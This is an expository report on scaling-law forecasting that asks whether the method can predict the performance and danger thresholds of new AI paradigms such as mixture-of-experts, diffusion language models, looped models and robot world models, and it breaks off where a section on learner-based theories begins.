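# Can scaling-law forecasting be carried over to a new AI paradigm?

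## How a scaling-law forecast is made, and which part could carry over

Scaling-law forecasting is a way to estimate how well a large AI system will perform before anyone builds it. Researchers train a series of small systems, plot each one's performance against the resources it used, fit a formula to the points, and use the formula to predict the performance of a much larger system. The practice developed around large language models, the text-predicting neural networks behind today's chatbots. Training one at full size can cost hundreds of millions of dollars, so a developer usually gets one attempt and wants to know beforehand how well the model will perform.

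Developers might also use the same technique to predict at what size a system would become dangerous, so that they could stop short of that size or put safeguards in place first. But the best-known curves describe language models, and developers may not keep building those. A new paradigm here means a way of building AI systems that is different enough in its training objective, architecture or use of compute that nobody can assume the curves fitted to earlier systems still hold. It is an open question whether the procedure used to make those curves would work again on the new paradigm's own small runs.

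### Compute, loss and the law that connects them

A neural network's parameters are the adjustable numbers that determine its output, and a large language model has many billions of them. In training, a program feeds the network text, compares its predictions with what actually came next, and adjusts the parameters slightly to improve the predictions. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, counted in FLOP (one FLOP is one operation). For the transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) gives a rule of thumb of about 6 FLOP per parameter for every token, where a token is a word or part of one. Two of the six are for running the text through the network, and four are for calculating the corrections. Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 1.4 trillion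 tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10^23 FLOP.

Loss measures how badly the network predicts text. It is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the network gave to the token that came next, averaged over a large body of text. A network that always gave the right token a probability of 10% would have a loss of 2.3, and one that always gave it 50% would have a loss of 0.69. Loss cannot reach zero, because text is partly unpredictable to any reader.

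A scaling law is an empirical formula relating a measure such as loss to compute, model size or data. For compute the usual form is

L(C) = E + A·C^(−α)

where C is the training compute in FLOP and L(C) is the loss of a system that used that much compute, well spent. E is the irreducible loss, the floor that comes from the unpredictability of the text itself. The other term, A·C^(−α), is the reducible loss. Its coefficient A sets the starting level and its exponent α sets the speed of improvement, since each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the reducible loss by 10^(−α). With α = 0.05 the multiplier is 0.89, a cut of 11 per cent for ten times the compute. On logarithmic axes the reducible loss is a straight line of slope −α, and extrapolating means extending the line.

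Kaplan and colleagues found an exponent of about 0.050 and used no floor term (E = 0). The trend held over eight orders of magnitude of compute. They knew a floor had to exist but saw no sign that their models were approaching it. Theorists have proposed reasons why such lines appear, but forecasters work from the measured points. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an international expert review, calls scaling laws empirical regularities, with no mathematical guarantee that they hold at untested scales.

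### From small runs to a forecast

A scaling-law forecast starts with choosing a measure of performance. Language modelling happened to have a good one in loss, which varies smoothly and applies to both tiny and huge models. Good measures have been harder to find in other fields. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (Zheng, Lyle and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that learn from reward in video games and found that the average game score extrapolated badly, while a chess-style rating extrapolated well.

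The next part is the recipe, which is everything about the training that the experimenter controls: the algorithm, the data, the numerical precision, and the settings known as hyperparameters. A small fault in the recipe can distort the forecast badly, as the field's best-known disagreement shows. Kaplan and colleagues had concluded that a developer with ten times more compute should make the model about 5.5 times larger and give it only 1.8 times more text. Two years later Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, concluded that model and text should grow in equal proportion, by a factor of about 3.2 each. They traced much of the difference to one hyperparameter, the learning rate, which sets how much each training step changes the parameters and normally shrinks during a run. Kaplan and colleagues had used the same learning-rate schedule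 for every run. The loss measured partway through a run, before the rate had come down, was worse than the same model would have achieved in a run planned to end at that point, so training on less text looked less effective than it was. Their models were also mostly much smaller, many under 100 million parameters, and the trend bends slightly at larger sizes. Meanwhile, developers had followed the earlier advice and built models too large for the amount of text they were trained on.

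The small runs need some design, because the same compute can train a large model on little text or a small model on a lot. A curve fitted to badly balanced runs would partly reflect the imbalance. In one of the three approaches they compared, Hoffmann and colleagues dealt with this using isoFLOP profiles. They picked nine compute budgets between 6 × 10^18 and 3 × 10^21 FLOP and trained models of many sizes at each, adjusting the amount of text so that every run at a given budget used the same compute. They fitted a parabola to loss against model size at each budget, and its minimum gave the best size for that budget. They then fitted a power law to the nine minima to estimate the best model size for any compute budget C, and found that it grows as C^0.49.

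Fitting can also take in all the runs at once. For this Hoffmann and colleagues used a formula with separate terms for model size and data. In slightly altered lettering it is

L(N, D) = E + P/N^p + Q/D^q

where N is the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens, E the same floor as before, and P, Q, p and q are numbers to fit. The P term is the penalty for having a finite model and the Q term the penalty for finite training. If one splits each budget so as to minimise this loss, using C = 6ND, the formula collapses into the simple law in C, with α = pq/(p + q). *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) describes the two-term form as still the basis for applying scaling laws to pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from general text.

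Extrapolation is then arithmetic, and the last step is to check the prediction against a larger run. Hoffmann and colleagues predicted that Gopher, a DeepMind language model with 280 billion parameters, was about four times too big for its compute of 5.76 × 10^23 FLOP. They used the same compute to train a 70-billion-parameter model, Chinchilla, on over four times as much text, and it beat Gopher on a large range of tests. The extrapolation ratio (the compute of the predicted run divided by that of the largest run in the fit) was about 190 for the isoFLOP profiles. Zheng and colleagues object that neither of the two classic studies validated its predictions at larger scale. That seems too harsh on the advice about model size, which Chinchilla did test, but it is fair about the loss curve, because beating Gopher doesn't show that Chinchilla's loss matched a value predicted in advance.

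### What belongs to the curve and what to the method

A fitted curve is a scaling law with its numbers filled in for one paradigm and one recipe, and the scaling-law method is the procedure that produces it. The distinction matters because some of the published numbers for Chinchilla were wrong, but the method still gave a usable answer when rerun with more care. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt, partly reconstructed the original data and found that the published numbers for the two-term formula fit that data poorly. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, reports that later researchers reproduced the advice to grow model and data together and found it robust to sizeable perturbations.

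Even within one paradigm, a curve can go out of date quickly. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* cites an experiment on reinforcement learning for language models where a better recipe more than doubled the slope of improvement. A change of architecture also gives a new curve. Kaplan and colleagues trained LSTMs, an older type of network that reads text one token at a time, on the same data as their transformers. The LSTMs matched the transformers on tokens near the start of a passage but fell behind on later ones.

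As an invented example, suppose that an old and a new paradigm have the same floor, but the old one's reducible loss is 2·(C/10^18)^(−0.05) and the new one's is 3·(C/10^18)^(−0.08).

| Training compute (FLOP) | Old paradigm | New paradigm |
|---|---|---|
| 10^18 | 2.00 | 3.00 |
| 10^20 | 1.59 | 2.08 |
| 10^22 | 1.26 | 1.44 |
| 10^24 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| 10^26 | 0.80 | 0.69 |

At 10^20 FLOP the new paradigm looks clearly worse, and a laboratory comparing the two at that scale might well drop it. The lines cross near 7 × 10^23 FLOP. At 10^26 FLOP the old paradigm would need about 19 times as much compute to match the new one.

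The new paradigm's own small runs could reveal this, but the old curve could not, because it was fitted without data from the new paradigm. Runs at 10^18, 10^19 and 10^20 FLOP would give losses of 3.00, 2.50 and 2.08, a fall of 17 per cent for each tenfold increase in compute, against 11 per cent for the old paradigm. Extending both lines would then reveal the crossing, but the extrapolation ratio would be over 7,000, and a small error in the exponent would move the crossing a long way. The example also assumes that both paradigms share one measure. Kaplan and colleagues warn that their coefficients depend on how the text is cut into tokens and have no fundamental meaning, and a paradigm that does not predict text might have no comparable loss.

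### The optimistic argument, in five premises

The hope, then, is that whatever replaces or joins the language model will have a curve of its own, and that researchers will find it early enough. For that to protect anyone, five things have to be true:

1. The new paradigm improves smoothly with scale on some quantity that researchers can measure.
2. The improvement already shows in runs far below dangerous scale.
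3. Researchers can tie the measured quantity to dangerous abilities.
4. Somebody runs the experiments, and the people in a position to act learn the result.
5. Enough time remains for them to act.

No author seems to state the whole argument. The list combines pieces that several authors defend, usually for other purposes. The argument depends on all five premises. If each had an independent 80% chance of being true, the chance that all five were true would be only about one in three.

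Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) comes closest to saying outright that scaling laws would carry over to a new paradigm. It says that even a radically different training technique "will likely follow its own scaling law", citing the comparison of transformers with LSTMs. It considers a discontinuous improvement over earlier techniques possible but unlikely. It does not extend this expectation to a true paradigm shift, which it says would require the company to fundamentally rethink its approach. But DeepMind defines its current paradigm very broadly, to include nearly anything that relies on learning, search and growing compute. Its examples of a real alternative are systems that hardly learn at all and emulations of human brains. DeepMind's claim therefore covers much of what this report would call a new paradigm, but the precedent it cites compares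 only two architectures with the same objective and the same data.

Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, makes a stronger claim about smooth improvement. In Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Dario Amodei* (2026), he describes a hypothesis he has held since 2017, that compute, data, training time and an objective that can keep scaling matter a great deal, while clever techniques matter little. He says the hypothesis was never specifically about language models. When Patel remarks that reinforcement learning has no publicly known scaling law, Amodei reports that it now scales as pretraining did, on a wide variety of tasks. Both may have been right, but Patel's point matters more to a forecaster outside the company.

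AI safety researchers Steven Byrnes and Ryan Greenblatt disagree, in the comments on Byrnes's essay *Foom & Doom 1*, about whether small or early versions of a new paradigm would give any sign of what is coming. Greenblatt argues that a weaker version of any powerful new paradigm will come first, probably running on a massive amount of compute, and will take a reasonable time to pass through the range of human ability. Byrnes replies that a brain-like system would do nothing impressive until the work was almost finished, with perhaps 0 to 30 person-years of research left before superintelligence. He also expects the new paradigm to need "frighteningly little training compute", which would leave little room for small runs below the dangerous scale. Even if Greenblatt is right, a weak early version would give forecasters a curve only if somebody could measure it at several sizes.

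The measure is an unreliable guide to dangerous abilities, even for language models. According to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), aggregate loss is predictable before training, but individual abilities can appear too abruptly to be extrapolated this way. Averages over many tests are easier to predict, and DeepMind cites a study that predicted average error on 17 tasks to within one percentage point from runs with a twentieth of the compute. But an average may not capture the danger, because a model whose mean performance improves smoothly can still fail catastrophically in rare cases (*From Approximation to Emergence*, 2026).

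Commercial incentives make it likely that somebody will run the experiments. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026) observes that developers will always need to estimate performance from small scale when they tune a recipe. It also found little data for outsiders to use, since only one of its five language-model families was a deliberate series of sizes trained on a single data recipe. Regulators used to need less information. According to *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025), they could see who was scaling up by tracking chips and energy, and could roughly predict from the pretraining laws what a run would produce. Neither method is certain to work for a paradigm that has different compute needs and an unpublished scaling curve.

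Scott Alexander's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026) argues that a new paradigm will most likely start where language models stop working and progress at the same rate, so the existing trend is already the best forecast of timing. He bases this on how earlier paradigms took over when their predecessors ran out, but gives no measured curve. In the invented example, the new paradigm takes over at the old one's level, but its exponent is 60 per cent larger. Alexander also observes that most of the five years between the transformer and ChatGPT went on scaling up, which the leading companies have now done, so a new paradigm could leave less time to act. The crossing point in the example, 7 × 10^23 FLOP, is only slightly more than DeepMind used to train Gopher, so a company with today's data centres could go from a 10^20 FLOP experiment to a system past the crossing in a single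 run.

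## Laws refitted for vision, diffusion, mixture-of-experts, looped and world models

DeepMind's precedent for expecting a new technique to follow its own scaling law was a comparison of two architectures trained on the same text. Researchers have also fitted laws to image models, to language models that use only part of their network at a time, to language models that write by removing noise, and to models that predict what a robot's cameras will show next. Agents that learn from reward are a harder case because, unlike all of these models, they have no training loss.

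Researchers refitted the laws for images first. In 2020 Henighan and colleagues trained networks to predict images piece by piece, the way a language model predicts text, and did the same with video and other kinds of data. They used the simple law in compute with its floor E, and fitted new numbers for each kind of data. A year later Zhai and colleagues fitted laws to vision transformers, which sort images into categories instead of predicting the next element. Smooth scaling was evidently not specific to text. But both groups kept the transformer, and Henighan's group also kept the objective, so these are mild tests of whether scaling laws carry over to a new paradigm.

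### Mixture-of-experts: two sizes instead of one

An ordinary, or dense, language model uses every parameter on every token. A mixture-of-experts model replaces some of its layers with sets of parallel sub-networks, called experts, and a small component called the router picks a few of them for each token. The model therefore has two sizes, the total number of parameters, N, and the number active on any one token, N_a. Training on D tokens takes roughly 6·N_a·D FLOP, so a developer can enlarge the model by adding experts with almost no increase in compute. Many of the large commercial language models now use this design.

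The dense law includes only one measure of model size. In *Holistic Scaling Laws for Optimal Mixture-of-Experts Architecture Optimization*, Wan, Han and colleagues (2026) compare three models that need nearly the same compute per token but range from 5.28 to 10.02 billion total parameters. A formula that measures size only by compute per token cannot distinguish them. Using total parameters instead does not help either. In *Towards a Comprehensive Scaling Law of Mixture-of-Experts*, Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2025) kept total parameters and data constant while making the experts larger and fewer, which raised the number of active parameters. Loss first fell, roughly following a power law, then rose once too large a share of the model was active and the router had too few experts to combine. A power law in one measure of size cannot fit both the fall and the rise.

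Their remedy was to keep the formula of Hoffmann and colleagues and add two terms. In the lettering used earlier it becomes

L(N, N_a, D) = E + P/N^p + Q/D^q + R/N_a^p + H·(N_a/N)

where R and H are new numbers to fit. The R term is the penalty for having few active parameters. The H term grows with the active share N_a/N, which is the opposite of sparsity. Because these two terms pull in opposite directions, each total size has a best active share, and setting the derivative with respect to N_a to zero gives it:

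N_a/N = (pR/H)^(1/(1+p)) · N^(−p/(1+p))

The exponent on N is negative, so larger models should be sparser. The full law also includes the number of experts active per token and the fraction of those that process every token regardless of the router. Zhao and colleagues fitted its 12 constants using 446 runs.

They fitted the law on models of up to 3.4 billion total parameters and 50 billion tokens, then checked it on models of up to 9 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens. The average error in predicted loss was 0.0059, against 0.0152 and 0.0179 for two existing laws. This is a good result, but the largest model in the check was less than three times the size of the largest used for fitting. They also recommend keeping about 20% of the parameters active in a trillion-parameter model, or 5 to 9% once cost matters, though such a model would be more than 100 times larger than any they checked.

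Researchers follow much the same procedure as before. They train small models, vary one thing at a time, fit a curve and test it on something larger, but they now need more small runs. Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 models to fit five numbers, or about 80 runs per number. The mixture-of-experts law used 446 runs, or about 37 per number. Wan and colleagues regard this as a general weakness of such laws, since every new variable adds coefficients and few groups add runs in proportion. They count 16 dimensions in the design of a mixture-of-experts model. To keep the search manageable, they fixed many of these by convention (for example, 288 experts with 8 active) and showed that one of the remaining dimensions barely affects which design is best. They still trained more than 670 models. A paradigm with many unfamiliar design choices could therefore take a long time to yield a trustworthy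 curve, even if it scales smoothly.

The first attempt at a scaling law for mixture-of-experts models also gave the wrong answer on an important point, whether their advantage over dense models lasts at large scale. Clark and colleagues (2022) concluded that mixture-of-experts models are more efficient only up to a certain size. *Joint MoE Scaling Laws* (Ludziejewski, Pióro and colleagues, 2025) found that the advantage grows with scale, and that for a given compute budget more experts always help as long as the developer adjusts model size and data to suit.

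The difference comes from how the two groups designed their small runs. Clark and colleagues varied the model's size and the number of experts but kept the amount of text fixed. The benefit of experts does shrink as the model grows if the amount of text is fixed, but for a model of fixed size it grows with the amount of text, and a developer with more compute would normally increase both. Ludziejewski and colleagues varied all three quantities in more than 280 runs. In their law, the exponents for model size and data depend on the number of experts, and a dense model is the case of one expert. Under this law, the best dense model at 10^20 FLOP has 1.7 billion parameters and is trained on 9.7 billion tokens, while the best 32-expert model has 669 million active parameters and is trained on 24.9 billion tokens.

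This error resembles the learning-rate mistake in the earliest language-model laws. In both cases the researchers measured the right paradigm and got a smooth curve, but they kept fixed a quantity that should have changed with scale. For forecasting danger, the 2022 error was also in the worse direction, because it made the new paradigm look weaker at scale than it was.

### Diffusion language models and the sixteenfold gap

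Diffusion changes the training objective, so it is a stronger test of whether scaling laws carry over than a change of architecture. In image generation, where the method became popular, a network learns to remove noise added to pictures. It can then turn pure noise into a new picture in a series of steps. These image generators also moved to transformers, and their training loss follows a power law in compute.

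Text needs a different sort of noise. In masked diffusion, a program hides random tokens in a passage and the network learns to fill them in. To write, the model starts with every token hidden and fills them in over several steps, often several tokens at a time. This can be faster than using an ordinary, autoregressive language model, which writes one token at a time from left to right. Uniform diffusion, a variant, replaces tokens with random other tokens instead of hiding them. The network then has to work out which tokens are wrong and what should replace them, but it can also revise what it has already written.

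Loss is harder to measure for a diffusion model than for an autoregressive one. An autoregressive model gives a passage an exact probability, which is the product of the probabilities it gave to each token. A diffusion model could fill in the same passage in many orders, so researchers have usually used an upper limit on its loss, averaged over random orders. The true loss may be lower by an unknown amount.

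Using this limit, Nie and colleagues found in 2025 that a masked diffusion model needs about 16 times as much training compute as an autoregressive model to reach the same loss. The figure became the standard argument against training such models from scratch. Sahoo, Lemercier and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Beyond Masked Diffusion Language Models*, reproduced it and reduced it to 14 with a simpler training loss. They also found multiples of 23 for a uniform model and 32 for a hybrid. In every case, the scaling law in compute had about the same exponent as the autoregressive one but a worse coefficient, so the gap would not close soon.

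A sixteenfold gap in compute corresponds to only a 16 per cent difference in loss, given the exponent of about 0.062 that later measurements found for autoregressive models. Because the curve is so flat, even a small bias in the measured loss produces a large error in the compute estimate.

*Revisiting the 16x Pretraining Compute Gap between Diffusion and Autoregressive Language Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, October 2026) measured the gap again, using about 1,700 models at five compute budgets from 6 × 10^18 to 10^20 FLOP. Under the old scoring method, the masked diffusion model needed 17.8 times the compute of an autoregressive one, close to the original figure. Scoring the same trained models by their exact loss when filling in tokens in the order they would actually use, most confident guess first, reduced the multiple to 12.8.

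The rest of the reduction came from building the models differently. Most recent diffusion language models divide the text into blocks, work through them from left to right, and use diffusion only inside each block. With blocks of 32 tokens, this reduced the multiple to 9.6. Splitting the network in two, with one part processing the finished text and the other filling in the current block, reduced it to 7.8. Smaller blocks lowered it further, to 4.6 with 8 tokens and 3.0 with 4.

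Some of that progress consists of moving back towards the old paradigm, since a block of one token would be ordinary left-to-right prediction. Wang and colleagues take the result as evidence that a left-to-right bias helps a network learn language. Still, developers now train the block designs. A forecaster who had used the sixteenfold figure to predict when diffusion models would match a given autoregressive model would have overestimated the compute needed by a factor of about five for the smallest blocks.

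The group also tested the new curves at 3 × 10^20 FLOP, an extrapolation ratio of only three, and all three kinds of model they trained had a loss about 1.1% higher than predicted. Because the curves are so flat, that is the loss the formula would give for about 16% less compute. The likely cause is that the group left out the floor term to stay comparable with earlier work, and this omission would matter more at larger extrapolations. The predicted gap between paradigms was much more accurate. With 16-token blocks, the diffusion model's loss was 0.262 above the autoregressive model's, against a prediction of 0.257. Subtracting one loss from the other cancels any error they share, so such laws may be more reliable for ranking two paradigms than for predicting how good either will be, which a forecast of danger requires.

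### Disagreement over how to spend the compute

Groups studying diffusion language models also disagree about how large the model should be for a given compute budget. In *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models*, Ni, Liu and colleagues (2025) found that model size and data should grow at nearly the same pace, as in autoregressive models. But at equal compute, their diffusion models did best with fewer parameters and 2 to 5 times as many tokens as autoregressive models. For a 10-billion-parameter model, they recommend 825 billion tokens, where the law of Hoffmann and colleagues gives 205 billion.

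von Rütte, Fluri and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behavior of Discrete Diffusion Language Models*, came to nearly the opposite view, that model size should grow faster than in autoregressive models and data more slowly. The exponents below say how the best model size and the best amount of data grow with compute. An exponent of 0.5 means that a hundredfold increase in compute calls for a tenfold increase in that quantity.

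| Study | Kind of model | Model size | Data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ni and colleagues | masked diffusion | 0.514 | 0.486 |
| von Rütte and colleagues | masked diffusion | 0.566 | 0.434 |
| von Rütte and colleagues | uniform diffusion | 0.589 | 0.411 |
| Nie and colleagues | masked diffusion | 0.634 | 0.366 |
| Nie and colleagues | autoregressive | 0.644 | 0.356 |
| Hoffmann and colleagues | autoregressive | 0.49 | 0.51 |

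As compute grows from 10^20 to 10^24 FLOP, the lowest masked-diffusion exponent implies making the model about 110 times larger, and the highest about 340 times larger. The two autoregressive rows suggest that much of this spread has little to do with diffusion. Nie and colleagues trained both kinds of model with one recipe and got exponents far above Hoffmann's for both, with the diffusion model's slightly lower. von Rütte and colleagues, who read Nie's exponents off the published plots, object that Nie's group used one learning rate and one batch size throughout and assumed that the floor on the loss was zero. They tuned both settings at every scale themselves. But they trained no autoregressive models for comparison, relying instead on exponents from other laboratories' data, and they warn that such exponents shift with the data. The claim that diffusion calls for faster growth in model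 size is therefore less certain than the individual exponents suggest.

The groups also disagree about which kind of diffusion is better. Ni and colleagues found that masked diffusion performed far better than uniform diffusion in models with a billion parameters. Von Rütte and colleagues found that the difference in loss shrank from 3.2% at 10^18 FLOP to 1.7% at 10^21, and they expect uniform diffusion to catch up.

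Their forecast of the loss nonetheless held well beyond the fitted range. They fitted their laws on models with between 25 and 570 million parameters, then trained a uniform diffusion model with 10 billion parameters on 10^22 FLOP, about 50 times the compute of the largest run in the fit. Its loss was close to the extrapolated line. This is among the best evidence that forecasting can carry over to a new paradigm, since the objective was new and the extrapolation was long. The forecast could hold despite the disagreement over allocation because an isoFLOP profile is nearly flat around its minimum, so a somewhat wrong model size raises the loss only slightly. That disagreement therefore matters less for predicting how good a system will be than for building it.

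Even a good forecast of loss may mislead about ability across paradigms. Sahoo and colleagues trained four kinds of model at 1.7 billion parameters and fine-tuned them on school mathematics problems. The uniform diffusion model solved 65.8% of the test, the autoregressive model 62.9% and the masked diffusion model 58.8%, although the uniform model should have scored lowest of the three judging by loss. They conclude that loss is informative within one diffusion family but can mislead across families, partly because each family has its own upper bound and some bounds are tighter than others.

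### Looped models and latent world models

A looped language model sends its data through the same block of layers several times, so it can do more computation without storing more parameters. The dense law fails here, much as it does for mixture-of-experts models, because parameters and computation no longer increase together. For Parcae, one family of looped models, a law fitted to small runs predicted the loss of held-out models with errors of 1.3% and 0.8%. Such laws add a recurrence-equivalence exponent, φ, which measures how much repeated passes help. Running one block r times does as much good as r^φ separate blocks, so repetition is as good as new layers when φ = 1 and adds nothing when φ = 0. If φ were one half, four passes would be worth two blocks. Once researchers have measured φ, they can convert a looped model into an ordinary one of equivalent size and use the dense law.

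World models are further from language. A world model predicts how an environment will change in response to an action. *RoboJEPA* (Zholus, Beltran-Velez et al., October 2026) reports a scaling law for such models, trained on about 15,000 hours of video from 12 kinds of robot. A separate network, the encoder, turns each camera image into a grid of numbers that describe its contents, and the world model predicts the next grid rather than the next image's pixels. To plan, the robot's software tries many sequences of actions in the model and picks the one whose predicted outcome is closest to a picture of the goal. The loss is the average distance between predicted and actual grids over the next nine steps.

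The group trained models with between 22 million and 8 billion parameters, on 2 × 10^19 to 9.5 × 10^22 FLOP. The usual law did not fit best. They chose one in which the exponent itself changes with compute:

L(C) = E + A·C^(α − γ·ln C)

With γ = 0 this is the ordinary law, apart from the sign of α. Otherwise, the reducible loss follows a parabola on logarithmic axes instead of a straight line. The fit to a set of real-robot recordings gives α = 1.91 and γ = 0.023, so the slope, α − 2γ·ln C, steepens from about −0.22 at 10^20 FLOP to −0.43 at 10^22. The formula also predicts that loss rises with compute below about 10^18 FLOP, which makes no sense, so it can only describe the range the group measured and some distance around it.

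To test it, Zholus and colleagues fitted four candidate formulas to the models with up to 2 billion parameters and predicted the loss of those with 4 and 8 billion. The curved law's predictions were off by 0.0006 on the real-robot recordings and 0.0014 in a simulated kitchen, less than 1% of the loss in both cases. The ordinary law's were off by 0.0020 and 0.0037. This is less impressive than it looks, because the group picked the formula that did best on the large models, so those models no longer test it independently. The 8-billion-parameter model also uses only about 3.8 times as much compute per training step as the 2-billion-parameter one, so if the runs were of similar length, the extrapolation ratio was about four.

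The two formulas give similar predictions inside the measured range but diverge outside it. With the published numbers for the simulated kitchen, they agree to within about 1% at 10^22 FLOP, but at 10^24 FLOP the ordinary law predicts a loss of 0.153 and the curved law 0.175. Their loss floors differ even more, at 0.075 and 0.171. Under the ordinary law the paradigm still has a lot of room to improve, while under the curved law it has almost none, at least with its current data.

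The law also covers only the world model, because the group scaled that model while keeping the parameters of its encoder fixed. They first tried an earlier encoder, V-JEPA 2, but could not get a scaling law with it. Beyond a certain size the world model often collapsed in training, and adding data often made training unstable. With the next version, V-JEPA 2.1, the same approach scaled predictably.

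Whether this paradigm had a scaling law depended on the encoder, and standard tests would not have revealed which encoder would work. The two score within half a percentage point of each other at recognising images and actions, and the older one is better on a test of intuitive physics (66.0% against 58.8%). The newer one is much better at tasks that need detail at every point of the image, such as outlining objects, where it scores 47.9 against 24.4. Zholus and colleagues suspect that this strength is why the newer one worked, though they ran no controlled comparison.

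The robots' abilities only partly followed the loss. At around 10^20 FLOP of training, simulated robots learned to move an arm to a given position, and at about 3 × 10^20 they learned to do so while holding an object. Steering around an obstacle at first showed no clear trend with compute, and smaller models often beat larger ones. After the group trained the models to predict ten steps ahead instead of two during the last phase of training, this ability improved sharply near 10^21 FLOP. No model could push an object to a target until about 10^22 FLOP, after which all of them began to succeed. A forecaster with only the runs below that point would have seen a smooth loss curve and a success rate of zero on this task.

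### The approaches that never got a law

All the laws in this section come from systems that already worked. Groups whose runs collapse have no curve to fit, and groups whose method falls further behind as it grows have little reason to train hundreds more models to document it. The published record would therefore favor the optimists even if many new approaches scaled badly. The trouble with V-JEPA 2, for example, is reported in the last appendix of a paper about the encoder that replaced it, and might not have been published without that replacement.

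Some published reports of poor scaling did not last. One, from 2022, concluded that mixture-of-experts models lose their advantage at large sizes. Another concerned continuous diffusion, which adds gradual numerical noise to a representation of the text instead of swapping whole tokens. The study that introduced Plaid, a continuous diffusion model, reported that it needed 64 times the compute of an autoregressive model, and others often cited this as proof that the approach scales poorly. *Continuous Diffusion Scales Competitively with Discrete Diffusion for Language* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gave Plaid a modern transformer and measured it with the same data and compute budgets that other diffusion models had used. Plaid then needed 20 times the compute of an autoregressive model, compared with 14 times for masked diffusion and 22 times for uniform diffusion.

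A reported failure may be due to the recipe rather than the approach, and better recipes have rescued some approaches. But these rescues are also a selected sample, because people revisit old failures when they expect to overturn them. A rescue that comes years later also doesn't help a forecaster who needed the right curve at the time. None of these studies counts the approaches that researchers tried and dropped, so we can't calculate a success rate from them. The sample is also narrow, because the mixture-of-experts, diffusion and looped language models and the robot world model are all transformers that learn to predict or restore data, so they are more alike than the word "paradigm" suggests.

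The selection matters less for safety than it first appears, because an approach that never scales will not reach a dangerous size, so safety does not require a law for it. The worrying case is an approach that scales unevenly, either because it trains unstably until somebody finds the right component or because it shows nothing useful until it passes some threshold. Such a system could become dangerous even if its small runs never produced a smooth scaling curve. V-JEPA 2 is a small example of the first kind and the object-pushing robots are a small example of the second. We know about both only because each occurred within a project that otherwise went well.

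## Why smooth scaling might or might not reappear

The published record favors approaches that worked, so we can't use refitted laws to estimate how likely the next paradigm is to improve smoothly. A theory of what causes scaling laws might let us estimate this. If a new paradigm would share that cause with language models, forecasters have a reason to expect a scaling law before anyone has trained even a small system.

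Most proposed explanations of the power law are either data-based, tracing it to the statistics of the data, or learner-based, tracing it to the network's components and how it trains. In *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization*, a review for physicists, Lavie, Levi and Kahn (2026) describe the data-based view as a leading hypothesis. They also warn that exponents are not necessarily universal, since they can change with how researchers pre-process the data.

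### Power laws inherited from the data

As an invented example, suppose that handling text requires many separate skills, from spelling a common word to completing a rare proverb. A model learns the most frequent skills first, and a larger model can learn more skills. A model's error is the share of occasions that require a skill it hasn't learned. The table compares two kinds of text. In one, the i-th most common skill has a frequency proportional to 1/i^1.5, a power law. In the other, each skill is 1% less frequent than the one before.

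| Skills learned | Error with power-law frequencies | Error with each skill 1% rarer |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 24% | 90% |
| 100 | 7.6% | 37% |
| 1,000 | 2.4% | 0.004% |

With power-law frequencies, every tenfold increase in skills divides the error by a little over 3, so the error follows a power law with an exponent of 0.5. With the other frequencies, the error falls exponentially and would not form a straight line on logarithmic axes. In the power-law case, if a model must be trained on each skill a fixed number of times to learn it, reaching the i-th skill takes an amount of data D proportional to i^1.5, so the error falls as D^(−1/3).

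Nobody has a list of the skills in real language, so such examples are hard to test. Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, used two measurable statistics instead. One is how quickly the correlation between two tokens weakens as the distance between them, n, grows. They found that it falls roughly as n^(−β). A sample of D tokens contains random noise of about D^(−1/2), so a model can detect correlations only up to the distance at which they sink below the noise, which is proportional to D^(1/(2β)). The other statistic is how much the preceding text helps. Uncertainty about the next token falls towards its floor as n^(−γ) when a reader knows the previous n tokens. Putting the two together gives

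L(D) − E ∝ D^(−γ/(2β))

On this account, more data helps mainly because it lets the model make use of longer stretches of text.

For TinyStories, a collection of simple stories written by language models, the group measured β = 0.88 and γ = 0.325, which gives a predicted exponent of 0.185. For WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, the predicted exponent was 0.141. They then trained transformers from scratch on varying amounts of each dataset, and the losses fell at close to the predicted rates. They did not adjust any constant to make the exponents match. At the predicted rates, ten times as much data cuts the reducible loss by 35% for TinyStories and 28% for WikiText.

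The test covered only short distances. Even with the most data, the models could use correlations across only a few tens of tokens, whereas leading models accept more than 100,000 tokens. The group also had to estimate γ from trained models, because counting every possible context is infeasible. Several architectures gave the same value, so a forecaster could reuse it for a new paradigm that learns from the same text. For an unfamiliar kind of data, someone would first have to train a good model to estimate γ.

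The law requires a learner that quickly exploits whatever correlations the data reveal, but that learner need not be a transformer. Cagnetta and colleagues expect shallow networks to fail at this and to have much worse exponents. Many deep architectures might share the same exponent on a given dataset but have quite different coefficients. Cagnetta and colleagues call such a group a universality class, a term from the physics of phase transitions for systems that share exponents despite differing in detail. A better class may also exist. Convolutional networks, which apply the same small filter at every position, needed less data than transformers to learn some artificial datasets with a hierarchical structure.

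### Power laws made by the learner

*Neural Scaling Universality* (Liu and Gore, 2026) argues that the scaling exponents come from three features of today's language models and that the data mostly affect the coefficients.

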